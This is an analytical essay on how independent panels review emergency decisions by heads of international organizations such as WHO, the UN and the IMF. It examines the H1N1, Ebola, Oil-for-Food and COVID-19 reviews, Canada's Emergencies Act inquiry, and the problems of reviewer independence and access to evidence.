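# Independent reviews of how heads of international organizations led in emergencies

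## Emergency powers of international agency heads and how they are reviewed afterwards

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty and govern together, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) or the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The member states set its rules and budget, and an executive head runs it from day to day. This official is called the Secretary-General at the UN, the Director-General at WHO and the Managing Director at the IMF. The executive head normally carries out what the members have agreed, but when an emergency begins they have often not agreed on anything yet. An epidemic can cross a border before governments settle an agenda, so the executive head usually has to act first.

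Member states that delegate emergency powers in this way give up much of their control beforehand, but they can still examine the decisions later. An after-the-fact review examines whether an executive head's emergency decisions were sound. The UN, WHO and the IMF have all gone through such reviews since the late 1990s. Typically a small group of outsiders (former heads of government, professors of public health, a central banker) reads the files, interviews the people involved and publishes a report. Whether this holds anyone to account depends on what powers the official had and how accountability is defined.

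WHO is the clearest model, because its member states have written down in unusual detail what its executive head may do alone.

### What the Director-General may do

The International Health Regulations are a treaty that binds WHO's member states to rules for reporting and responding to disease that may cross borders. The current version dates from 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak exposed weaknesses in the older rules. The latest amendments took effect in September 2025. A government that finds a possible emergency on its territory must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. The Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern" (international health emergency for short), which is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response.

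The procedure starts when the Director-General consults the government of the affected country. If the two agree that an emergency exists, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, which measures to recommend. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether an emergency exists. The affected government may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. In both situations the committee only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision. Neither the affected state nor the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all WHO's members, can veto it.

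The Director-General also has considerable influence over the advice. He or she selects the committee's members from a standing roster, decides which of them to call for a given session, sets the agenda and supplies the draft recommendations. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, four members and an outside adviser declared consultancies or research funding from drug and vaccine makers or their trade federation. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists these interests and WHO's judgement that none justified excluding an expert.

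An emergency declaration gives the Director-General modest formal powers. The Director-General can issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or keeping borders open, but member states defined these as "non-binding advice" in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), the resolution that amended the Regulations. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they cannot continue beyond the second Assembly after the declaration. Governments may go further than WHO advises if they can give a public health reason. A declaration also allows WHO to share with all states information that a government had reported in confidence, and requires WHO to help countries obtain vaccines, medicines and equipment. Since September 2025 the Director-General can also declare a higher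 level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", though eleven states, including the United States, have rejected the amendments that created it.

The practical effect of an alarm is harder to measure. In *Coronavirus* (2020), Clift, a former adviser on global health at the think tank Chatham House, describes a declaration as a signal meant to spur governments to act and to raise money for poorer countries and for research. He counts at least 16 countries that announced lockdowns in the week after WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic, on 11 March 2020. He does not credit WHO with all of these, since by then governments could see the spread for themselves. Even a partial effect of that size is a lot of influence for one official whose advice is not binding. That influence can do harm if the alarm is late and more people die, or if it is needless and disrupts trade and travel and damages WHO's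 credibility. Clift suggests that criticism of WHO for overreacting to H1N1 may have contributed to its slowness over Ebola in 2014.

Until 2026, every Director-General had convened the IHR Emergency Committee before declaring an international health emergency. In 2009, the committee first met on 25 April, and the Director-General declared the emergency on its advice. On 17 May 2026, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the committee. In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, he told reporters that no Director-General had done this before. He cited the need for urgent action and his consultations with the two countries' health ministers. The committee first met within days of the declaration, and WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set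 out the temporary recommendations on 22 May.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the second paragraph of Article 12 of the Regulations as the legal basis. That paragraph applies when the Director-General and the affected states agree, and the committee is then consulted on the recommendations. The fourth paragraph of the same article includes the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider" in making the determination, which could be read strictly as requiring a meeting first. This matters little in practice where the affected governments consent and the committee later concurs, but it shows how far the power now extends, since one person declared an international health emergency before the official advisers had met. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 11,613 confirmed cases in the Democratic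 Republic of the Congo by 17 November, 5,678 of them fatal. The next day, the Director-General accepted the committee's advice that the emergency continued.

### Accountability, and how it differs from learning

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to check whether it exists in a given case, whereas people use the word for almost anything good in government. It is a relation between an actor, here the executive head, and a forum, meaning a person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can then question the actor and pass judgement, and finally the actor may face consequences.

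Some scholars hold that accountability requires only explanation and debate. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the official is merely supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. The forum that hears the official's account does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens calls such two-step arrangements "diagonal" accountability. The term fits review panels well, because a panel that examines WHO cannot dismiss or reprimand the Director-General, but the member states that receive its report can act on it.

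Bovens may define consequences too broadly. The definition includes damage to a reputation, and Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined by publicity about allegations of nepotism. By that standard, almost any critical report would count as having consequences, and the definition would no longer separate strong reviews from weak ones. A stricter test for an executive head is whether a body with power over the person's position received the findings and had to decide how to respond.

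The Regulations already provide for the first of the three stages. The Director-General must send every state the decision, the evidence for it and the committee's views, and must then make the information public. Bovens treats such transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinize what the official publishes. A review can add the second stage, a forum with the time and knowledge to ask, for example, why the Director-General waited a week or chose one reading of the data over another, while the third stage stays with the member states.

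Learning differs from accountability in that an organization can change how it works in light of its past performance without consequences for anyone. Suppose a panel finds that field reports reached headquarters too slowly. The organization then builds a faster reporting line, the next response improves, and every official keeps their job. Sometimes an official resigns instead, and the slow reporting line stays. Bovens counts learning among the purposes that accountability can serve, along with democratic control and preventing the abuse of power. He also mentions a more ritual benefit of public inquiries after disasters, which give victims a place to voice their grievances and help to close a painful period.

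Preventing abuse and promoting learning can conflict. To prevent abuse, a forum needs strong investigative powers and credible penalties. To promote learning, it needs officials to talk frankly about their mistakes, which they tend not to do when they fear for their careers. In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) ask whether a forum is strong enough that officials take it seriously in advance and "safe" enough that they do not become defensive. They conducted a field study of eight boards that oversee Dutch government agencies. The boards met the agencies' managers about every two months, mostly in private, and preferred informal advice to using their formal powers. Managers valued them as sparring partners, and when an agency clashed with its ministry, the board tended to take the agency's side. The arrangement worked well for learning but much less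 well for control, although managers still felt answerable because the boards had links to the minister. Eight national boards are limited evidence about world organizations, but an international panel that depends on officials' cooperation faces the same trade-off.

The mandates for reviews often emphasize learning. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for an "impartial, independent, and comprehensive" review of the international response to COVID-19. According to *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, the review was to examine experiences gained and lessons learned, and recommend how to improve capacities for the future. That mandate did not require the reviewers to assess whether a particular official decided well, though it did not forbid them from doing so.

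### Other ways to scrutinize an executive head

An after-the-fact review is easy to confuse with several older forms of scrutiny, which apply different standards and lead to different results.

Auditors work on a regular schedule and use prescribed norms to check whether an organization spent money lawfully and, increasingly, whether it spent it well. They can establish that an emergency fund paid for what it should have, but no such norm exists for judging whether the Director-General should have raised the alarm a week earlier. WHO also has a standing oversight committee for its emergencies programme, which advises the Director-General and reports to the Assembly. The committee follows the work continuously, whereas a panel reviews one crisis and then disbands.

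Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed legal standards. However, courts rarely review the emergency decisions of agency heads. The WHO Director-General's contract grants all the privileges and immunities of the office, and such immunities generally keep national courts from hearing cases about official acts. Even without immunity, a poor decision within the Director-General's lawful discretion would break no law.

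In a vote of confidence, a political body decides whether a leader may stay, and it needs no proof of fault. The European Parliament can force the European Commission to resign by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. WHO has no real equivalent. The Director-General's 2022 contract lets the Assembly dismiss the Director-General for "reasons of exceptional gravity likely to prejudice the interests of the Organization". An honest misjudgement in a crisis seems to fall far short of that standard. The Executive Board, the smaller elected body of member states, must propose the dismissal, and the Assembly must hear the Director-General first and give at least six months' notice. The ordinary political check is election. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Executive Board adopts process for election of next Director General*, the Board draws up a shortlist of three and the Assembly chooses,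 next in 2027. Nobody may serve more than two terms, so a Director-General in a second term does not face another election.

A misconduct investigation examines whether an official broke the rules of conduct, for example through fraud or harassment. WHO had no procedure for investigating its own head until the Assembly approved one in 2025. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General* points to a weakness in how cases begin, since WHO's internal oversight office, which works under the Director-General, must first find that the allegation merits further analysis. The Executive Board can also stop a case before the full investigation. Even a flawless procedure would not cover a decision that a Director-General made in good faith but got wrong, which only an after-the-fact review examines.

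### The main reviews

Seven reviews, two of them about the UN, provide most of the evidence on how agency heads use emergency powers and how that use is reviewed. Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, led the inquiry into the UN's actions during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led the inquiry into Oil-for-Food, the UN programme that let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food and medicine.

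Four of the reviews concern WHO. Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the Review Committee on H1N1. The Director-General convenes such committees of experts under the International Health Regulations to examine how the Regulations worked in a crisis. They only advise, but nobody may change a committee's report without its consent, and members who disagree may attach their own views. A second Review Committee examined COVID-19. Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, chaired the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (the Ebola Panel). Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, chaired the Independent Panel on COVID-19.

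The remaining review came from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, a permanent unit that works separately from the Fund's management. The office studied the IMF's part in the rescue loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal during the euro crisis.

| Review | Crisis | Year of report | Who ordered it | Whose conduct it examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsson inquiry | Genocide in Rwanda, 1994 | 1999 | UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, with the Security Council's approval | UN Secretariat, including Annan as the then head of peacekeeping; Security Council; member states |
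| Volcker committee | Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq | 2005 | Annan, with the Security Council's endorsement | UN officials, including Annan; Security Council; companies in the programme |
| Fineberg committee | H1N1 influenza, 2009–2010 | 2011 | WHO's Director-General, at the request of member states | WHO, including the Director-General; states bound by the Regulations |
| Ebola Panel | Ebola in West Africa, from 2014 | 2015 | WHO's Executive Board, through the Director-General | WHO at all levels; member states |
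| IMF Independent Evaluation Office | Euro crisis, from 2010 | 2016 | The office itself, which chooses its own subjects | IMF staff, management and Executive Board |
| Independent Panel | COVID-19 | 2021 | World Health Assembly, through the Director-General | WHO; national governments; the wider international system |
| COVID-19 Review Committee | COVID-19 | 2021 | WHO's Director-General, following the same Assembly request | WHO; the Emergency Committee; states bound by the Regulations |

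## Ordering the review and choosing the reviewers

In six of the seven reviews, the executive head of the organization under review appointed some or all of the reviewers. The exception was the review by the IMF's evaluation office. Whoever starts a review usually also influences its timing, questions and membership, so who starts it affects how far outsiders can trust the result.

### Four ways to start a review

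The quickest way to get a review is for the executive head to propose it. Kofi Annan did so twice as UN Secretary-General. In March 1999 he asked the Security Council to support the Rwanda inquiry, and the Council agreed about a week later. He appointed Carlsson along with a former South Korean foreign minister and a retired Nigerian general, and asked them to establish what happened from October 1993 to July 1994 and make recommendations. In 2004 he chose Volcker, along with a South African judge and a Swiss law professor, to investigate how the UN had run Oil-for-Food and whether its officials or contractors were corrupt. Volcker took the job only after the Security Council had backed the inquiry in a resolution that called on governments to cooperate.

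An executive head can order staff to help the reviewers and does not have to wait for nearly 200 governments to agree on terms. But the head can also choose not to propose a review, or propose it at a convenient moment. The Rwanda inquiry began almost five years after the genocide, and no rule required Annan to hold one.

When a governing body demands the review, the executive head cannot refuse. At a special session on Ebola in January 2015, WHO's Executive Board asked for outside experts to assess all aspects of WHO's response since the outbreak began. Director-General Margaret Chan set up the six-member Ebola Panel under Stocking that March. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for the COVID-19 review, which was to cover, among other things, WHO's actions "and their timelines". That phrase gave the reviewers a basis for asking whether the alarm came too late. The Assembly left the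 starting date to the Director-General, who was to begin "at the earliest appropriate moment" in consultation with member states. In July 2020 Tedros named Clark and Johnson Sirleaf as co-chairs of the Independent Panel, and they chose the other eleven members. In September he also convened the COVID-19 Review Committee.

A demand for a review from the member states carries more political weight than an offer from the official under review. It also takes longer, because governments must agree on the wording, and those that expect criticism of their own response have a reason to keep the mandate vague. At WHO, the governing bodies demanded a review but let the Director-General choose the reviewers.

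The IMF avoids this problem with a standing office, the Independent Evaluation Office, which its Executive Board created in 2001. The Board appoints the office's director for a single term, after which the director may not join the IMF's staff. The director hires the evaluators and chooses the subjects after consulting the Board, management and outsiders. The office can examine a rescue without anyone first conceding that it went badly, and the Managing Director has no say over who does the work. The office is less independent of the Board, which appoints the director and whose own conduct was among the subjects of the euro crisis evaluation.

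### An inquiry required by law

A law can also make the review automatic, though none of the seven reviews began this way. The International Health Regulations provide for periodic reviews of how they work, but declaring an emergency does not trigger one. Canada has such a law for its own government, and its first use shows that a fixed deadline can be effective.

Section 63 of Canada's *Emergencies Act* requires the federal cabinet to open an inquiry within 60 days after a declared emergency ends. The inquiry covers the circumstances that led to the declaration and the measures the government took. Both houses of Parliament must receive the report within 360 days after the emergency ends.

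The government first used the Act on 14 February 2022. Protesters, many in large trucks and many opposed to COVID-19 restrictions, had filled central Ottawa and blocked border crossings to the United States. The declaration let the government ban public assemblies and direct banks to freeze assets. The declaration ended on 23 February, and the government called the inquiry on 25 April, the last day the law allowed, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Government calls inquiry into use of Emergencies Act*.

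The Act leaves the choice of reviewer to the government. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, whose cabinet had declared the emergency, named Paul Rouleau, a judge of Ontario's appeal court, as the sole commissioner (Prime Minister of Canada, 2022). The terms also directed Rouleau to study subjects well beyond the cabinet's own decision: the convoy's growth and funding, disinformation, the economic damage and the work of the police.

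Rouleau's commission nevertheless reviewed more than 85,000 documents and interviewed 139 people over seven months, according to the Government of Canada. Parliament received the report on 17 February 2023, a day before the deadline. Rouleau concluded that the cabinet had met the "very high threshold" for using the Act, the Public Order Emergency Commission announced. *The Commission's Report*, from Canada's parliamentary television channel CPAC, also quotes him as saying that he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and that reasonable, informed people could reach a different conclusion.

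Several judges have since reached a different conclusion. In January 2024 Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that no national emergency had justified the use of the Act. According to a summary by the law firm Torys, *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government's powers* (2024), he also held that the inquiry did not remove the need for a court to review the decision. Three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling on 16 January 2026. According to the court's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), they found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. They also found that its measures infringed freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches.

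The government objects that the judges engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*). Canada has no final answer yet, because on 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*).

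Rouleau called the case close, and honest judges can disagree about a close case, so the disagreement does not prove that he favoured the government that appointed him. Still, Canadians got a second opinion from judges the Prime Minister had not picked for the task. The head of an international organization usually has immunity from national courts, so a review panel's verdict may be the only one, which makes the choice of its members more important.

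### When the official under review picks the reviewers

Under WHO's rules, the Director-General has most of the control over who sits on a Review Committee. He or she selects the members from the same standing roster that supplies the Emergency Committee, or from WHO's other expert advisory panels, and decides how many to invite, when they meet and for how long. The Director-General also appoints the experts on the roster, although each state may nominate one. The Regulations require a balance of regions, sexes, disciplines, scientific opinions, and developed and developing countries. They do not bar an expert who advised on an emergency from later reviewing it.

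This creates a conflict of interest, because the Director-General has a duty to appoint rigorous reviewers and a personal reason to prefer lenient ones. A Director-General acting in good faith may still trust people who have worked with WHO before, and such people tend to share its assumptions about when to raise an alarm. Experts who hope for another WHO appointment may soften a criticism without being asked. Even if none of this happens, outsiders who read a favorable review cannot tell whether the reviewers were lenient.

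There are practical reasons for the arrangement. WHO knows the few hundred people in the world who understand outbreak control, and a selection by 194 governments could easily turn into bargaining over nationality. Reviewers also have their own reputations to protect, particularly former heads of government and central bankers. The Carlsson and Volcker inquiries both criticized Annan, who had appointed them, and the Ebola Panel was harsh about WHO. A conflict of interest creates a risk of bias, but these reports suggest that prominent reviewers can resist it. The H1N1 review had a harder time persuading outsiders, partly because the charges against WHO were about conflicts of interest.

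### The H1N1 review

On 11 June 2009 Chan raised the H1N1 outbreak to Phase 6, the top of WHO's pandemic alert scale. This triggered some vaccine makers' advance-purchase agreements with governments. The virus then killed far fewer people than WHO and many governments had feared, and accusations against WHO began to appear in the press that July. In December the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union, called for an investigation.

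In January 2010 the Executive Board asked Chan to propose a way of assessing the response, and it approved her suggestion of a Review Committee. Chan, who was at the centre of the accusations, had therefore designed the inquiry that would deal with them. The committee's terms were to assess how the Regulations had worked, assess the global response, including WHO's role, and identify lessons for the future. The terms did not mention misconduct, but the committee decided to examine the criticisms of WHO as well.

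The most damaging criticisms came in June 2010, soon after the committee began work. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, reported that three experts who wrote parts of WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had received money from companies that stood to gain from it. One of them wrote the advice on antiviral drugs while Roche, the maker of Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy. The experts had disclosed their ties in medical journals or said they had filled in WHO's declaration-of-interest forms, but WHO did not publish the interests with the guidance, and Chan's office refused to release the forms. WHO was also keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's 16 members secret, except for that of its chair, John Mackenzie. In May 2009, WHO had removed the words "enormous numbers of deaths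 and illness" from an online description of a pandemic.

The money involved made the secrecy look worse. The *BMJ* editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* cited an investment bank's estimate that drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines alone.

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) went further. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, its rapporteur, the British member of parliament Flynn (2010), blamed WHO and European health authorities for distorting public health priorities. On 24 June the assembly adopted a text that called the seriousness of the pandemic "vastly overrated" and found "grave shortcomings" in the transparency of decisions (PACE, 2010). Chan had already replied to the *BMJ* in a letter on 8 June: "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (quoted in Mara, 2010, *WHO’s Chan Responds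 To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*).

The evidence that WHO had hidden its advisers' industry ties was much stronger than the evidence that those ties had changed any decision. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, made this point in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010), a report by his own research centre's news service. He argued that so few researchers worked on influenza drugs that excluding everyone with industry ties would exclude nearly all the expertise. His argument supports consulting such people, but it does not explain why WHO hid their interests from the governments that relied on the advice.

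#### Membership and procedure

The committee's membership was also open to criticism. Cohen and Carter found that 13 of its 29 original members came from the roster of experts under the Regulations, and they quoted the view that this might look "somewhat incestuous". This was a weak criticism of Chan, since the Regulations required her to draw on that roster. They also identified a more serious problem. Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, was a member of the committee that would review its advice.

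Mackenzie and three others resigned before the review ended, and he gave evidence to it instead. That left 25 members under Fineberg. About two-thirds of them worked for health ministries or public health institutes, many of which had managed their own response to the same pandemic. They knew the subject well, but they had reason to sympathize with officials who had preferred to overreact. PACE's *Recommendation 1929 (2010)* called the reviews at WHO "internal".

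The committee did much to address such doubts through its procedure. It opened every plenary session to governments, non-governmental organizations and the press, and met in private only to deliberate. Its report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), lists among the witnesses Flynn, the *BMJ*'s editor and a researcher who had questioned the evidence for flu drugs. Representatives of Roche, Novartis, GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur also testified. The members had access to WHO's internal files and released their draft conclusions for comment before a final meeting in March 2011. However, WHO staff wrote many of the background notes the members used.

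#### The verdict

The committee concluded that WHO had "performed well in many ways", had faced systemic difficulties and had shown some shortcomings. It found "no evidence of malfeasance". It held that critics who accused WHO of exaggeration could fairly judge it only by what people knew at the time, when early data from Mexico were alarming. On the charge of commercial influence, it reported that neither its interviews nor the documents showed any attempt by companies to sway WHO's decisions.

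The committee's finding of no evidence depends on how well it searched, and people who had changed their advice for money were unlikely to admit it in an interview. The timing of the declaration was a stronger argument. If WHO had wanted to trigger vaccine contracts, it should have moved to Phase 6 as early as it could. According to the committee, WHO instead waited until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities in several regions of the world. This is evidence against a rushed declaration, but it leaves open whether industry ties had shaped the drug guidance of 2004.

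The committee's criticisms of WHO were extensive, and many of them matched what the critics had said:

- WHO had no consistent way to describe how severe the pandemic was, although severity affects what governments and individuals should do.
- It changed its online descriptions of a pandemic without notice or explanation. The committee believed that WHO meant to correct them, since the official definition rested only on spread, but found that the silent edits invited suspicion.
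- Keeping the Emergency Committee's names secret "paradoxically fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide".
- WHO managed advisers' conflicts of interest too slowly and without a robust procedure. It published the names and declared interests only when the pandemic was over, in August 2010.
- Before the move from Phase 4 to Phase 5, WHO consulted only some of the Emergency Committee's members.
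- It stopped routine press conferences after declaring Phase 6, and it took almost five months to answer the first claims of industry influence.
- Donated vaccine arrived late. WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, but none was available before late February 2010.

The committee recommended that WHO appoint an ethics officer and disclose the interests of Emergency Committee members when it proposes to appoint them. The committee directed almost all its criticisms at "WHO" and seldom at a named official. But it recorded that the Director-General had decided to route all guidance through a single assistant, which created a backlog of unpublished documents.

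It is hard to establish how far the verdict persuaded the critics, who had distrusted the form of the review before its findings were published. When WHO published the committee members' names in August 2010, Flynn welcomed the step but renewed his demand for greater transparency, according to the Council of Europe's *As WHO Swine Flu advisors are revealed, PACE rapporteur renews call* (2010). Neither the *BMJ* nor the assembly has withdrawn its charges. The two sides eventually agreed on much of what WHO had done, including the secrecy and the unexplained edits, but continued to disagree about why WHO had done it.

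### Who controls evaluation in international organizations

The H1N1 review is a single case. Eckhard and Jankauskas (2019), in *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*, compared who could influence evaluations in 24 organizations in the UN system. They assessed the potential influence of member states and of each organization's own administration based on four resources: the power to decide what gets evaluated, control of staff and budget, access to the results, and access to the evaluators themselves. The administration had the greater potential influence in almost two-thirds of the organizations.

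The study measured what each side could do, and an administration with all four resources may still leave its evaluators alone. It also dealt with evaluation systems in general, whereas a crisis panel is a temporary body under much closer public attention. The four resources still help describe the H1N1 review. Chan proposed the subject and chose the members, and WHO's staff briefed them. The open sessions and the published draft gave governments and critics some access too.

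Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner examined whether control leads to more favourable reports, using evaluation reports from nine international organizations. They used machine learning to classify sentences and measured the share of positive assessments in each report. Reports that operational units commissioned were more positive than those from central evaluation offices, which are less involved in the work being evaluated. Part of the gap may arise because the two kinds of office choose different things to evaluate. Even so, the result is consistent with the worry about executive heads who appoint their own reviewers, and is a reason to prefer a standing office like the IMF's.

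### Signs that a panel is not independent

The clearest warning sign is a reviewer who took part in the decision under review, as Mackenzie had. This is easy to check when the organization publishes the names of its emergency advisers and its reviewers. In 2009 and 2010, WHO kept the names of all its emergency advisers except the chair secret, so the others could not be checked.

Dependence on the executive head for future work is harder to detect. A professor on a standing roster may expect further invitations, and a reviewer's employer may rely on the organization for grants. Published declarations of interest help only if they cover ties to the organization as well as to industry. A retired prime minister depends less on such work, but may be loyal to a government whose conduct the panel must also examine.

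The mandate deserves as much attention as the membership. A request for lessons learned lets a panel avoid the executive head's own decisions, and a long list of other subjects can crowd them out. Letting the executive head control the starting date is also a bad sign, because memories fade and staff leave if the review is delayed. Canada's 60-day limit for starting a review removes that danger.

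Panel members usually have other jobs, so the staff who select the documents and write the first drafts have great influence over the report. If those staff come from the departments under review and will return to them, appointing eminent panel members does little to protect the review's independence. Private hearings without hostile witnesses make the problem worse, as does letting the executive head edit the text before the member states see it.

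Appointment by the executive head is weak evidence that a reviewer lacks independence, because almost every review described here began that way, including some severe ones. It is more worrying alongside other signs, for instance if the same official also wrote the mandate and supplied the staff. A favourable verdict is even weaker evidence. Rouleau found for the government that had appointed him but described the case as close, and a commissioner who wanted mainly to protect that government would have had little reason to say so.

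## Getting the documents and the testimony

An executive head normally publishes a decision with the official reasons for it. To judge whether the decision was sound, a panel also needs to know what information reached the head and on which day, what the staff advised, and which options the head rejected. A decision log, a dated record of each choice and the reasons for it, provides most of this information if someone kept one. Emails and draft memos show what officials believed before anyone knew how the crisis would end. Interviews fill in what people never wrote down, including the head's own reasoning, but witnesses forget things and have reputations to protect.

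In June 1996 the UN needed a bank to hold the money from Iraq's oil sales under the Oil-for-Food programme. Its treasury compared four offers and ranked Credit Suisse first in every category, but six days later Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali chose Banque Nationale de Paris. The Independent Inquiry Committee into the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme, led by Paul Volcker, found no UN document that explained why (*Interim Report*, 2005). Boutros-Ghali first told investigators, in essence, that he had asked the Iraqi government for its preference and followed it. He later recalled that the United States had not wanted a Swiss bank. Finally, he wrote that he had made a "political decision" in agreement with the American and Iraqi delegations.

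These accounts can all be true, but they assign responsibility differently. A one-page note from 1996 might have settled the matter. A UN lawyer had asked for the paperwork that July. The official who ran the selection replied that the minutes were confidential and promised a briefing, which he never gave.

### Why panels cannot compel evidence

A national inquiry can often issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over records, as Rouleau could in Canada. International panels generally lack this power because the legal immunities of international organizations cover their archives as well as their officials. States agreed to these immunities so that no single government, especially the one hosting the headquarters, could put pressure on the organization. They also stop national courts from helping a review panel. State sovereignty is the other obstacle, since no government has to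 let outsiders question its officials or read its files.

The Volcker committee pointed out that even a subpoena from one country would have been of limited use. It could not have forced an international institution to hand over its records or anyone in another country to testify, and requests for information between governments routinely take months or years.

Panels therefore depend on the executive head, who as the employer can order staff to cooperate. Annan told all UN employees to preserve their records and answer Volcker's questions or face disciplinary action. The order worked well inside the UN, but Annan's own conduct was under review. The order also had little force over people who had left the UN, and none over governments or companies. With governments, Volcker's committee could only cite the Security Council's resolution. The Independent Panel on COVID-19 had even less to rely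 on. Its *Terms of Reference* (2020) gave it no power to compel evidence and provided only for seeking advice, experiences and facts from member states and experts.

### The Volcker inquiry

The Volcker inquiry made up for its lack of legal power with staff and money. By February 2005 it employed more than 75 people from 28 countries, including lawyers, accountants and former police investigators. They had conducted about 400 interviews in some 25 countries, about 150 of them with current and former UN employees. They scanned more than five million pages of UN documents to make them searchable, and copied the contents of scores of UN staff members' computers, including email. They also obtained records from about 30 financial institutions in seven countries and opened an office in Baghdad, where they questioned officials of the former government.

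The committee also gave people who expected criticism a reason to agree to an interview. Before it published an adverse finding about someone it had interviewed, it told that person what it proposed to say and invited a reply. Anyone who refused an interview got no advance notice, and the committee could report the refusal.

When Volcker took the job, he predicted that evidence from outside the UN would be the hardest to get (UN News, 2004), and he was largely right. The committee called its access to UN records and staff "quite satisfactory", but a few governments resisted and slowed it down. Some states insisted on written agreements first. Others made officials available only if the committee did not name them, so it cited those interviews by country. The US Department of Homeland Security withheld some relevant information.

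The inquiry had no subpoena power and could not punish anyone. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, therefore called it a "toothless paper tiger" in *The Volcker Oil-for-Food Commission*, but the inquiry's results do not support that description. Volcker (2005), in *Briefing by Paul A. Volcker*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the inquiry had found that Saddam Hussein's government siphoned off close to $2 billion by imposing surcharges on companies that bought its oil and demanding kickbacks from those that supplied humanitarian goods. Thousands of companies, other entities and individuals were complicit. The inquiry also concluded that the Security Council, the UN Secretariat and some UN agencies had failed in important respects and that corruption had marred their administration of the programme. Volcker acknowledged that the inquiry had not covered every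 aspect.

Few reviews could afford to copy this model. The inquiry had a budget of $30 million, according to the Heritage Foundation, and drew it from the share of Iraqi oil revenue set aside for the UN's administrative costs. Its methods also suited its subject, because bribes leave traces in bank accounts and an investigator can compare one company's records with another's. A panel studying an executive head's week of hesitation over an emergency declaration may find no evidence outside the organization, so it depends far more on internal messages and on what the head is willing to say.

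### Open files and small panels

WHO's panels had generous access but far fewer people to use it. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel reported that WHO gave it "unfettered access" to internal documents, and its members signed non-disclosure agreements before reading confidential ones. The six members met in Geneva for eight days in 2015 (30 March to 1 April, 19 to 21 April and 24 to 25 June). Between meetings, some of them visited Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the three worst-affected countries, and WHO's regional office for Africa. They questioned Director-General Chan, her deputy and regional directors, the UN's Ebola envoy, the first head of its Ebola mission, and aid groups such as Médecins Sans Frontières. The panel wrote that WHO staff spoke to its members "informally and openly".

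Unfettered access is useful only if reviewers have time to read the files. The panel's six members, who had other careers, could not search WHO's records in less than three months as thoroughly as Volcker's staff had searched the UN's. They often went back to WHO staff for information and clarification. That is sensible when time is short, but it lets the organization under review influence what the panel notices. The panel could correct for this by asking outsiders such as Médecins Sans Frontières, which had watched WHO while working in the affected countries and had no reason to protect it.

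The Independent Panel had more time and its own secretariat. It first met on 17 September 2020 and published its main report on 12 May 2021. Its only funding came from the compulsory dues of WHO's member states, and its members worked unpaid. Clark said that WHO had made its files "an open book", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Pandemic response probe says has full access to WHO files*. Cheng (2020) reported in *Members named to panel probing WHO's pandemic response* that the promised access covered emails as well as formal documents.

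Under its *Program of Work* (2020), the Independent Panel would first interview people whose positions or expertise made them important, ask them to suggest others, and stop when further interviews added nothing new. By January 2021 it had conducted almost 100 interviews and read hundreds of documents, according to its *Second Report on Progress* (2021). More than 100 experts, groups, officials and advocates also sent submissions through its website, as the panel noted in its main report.

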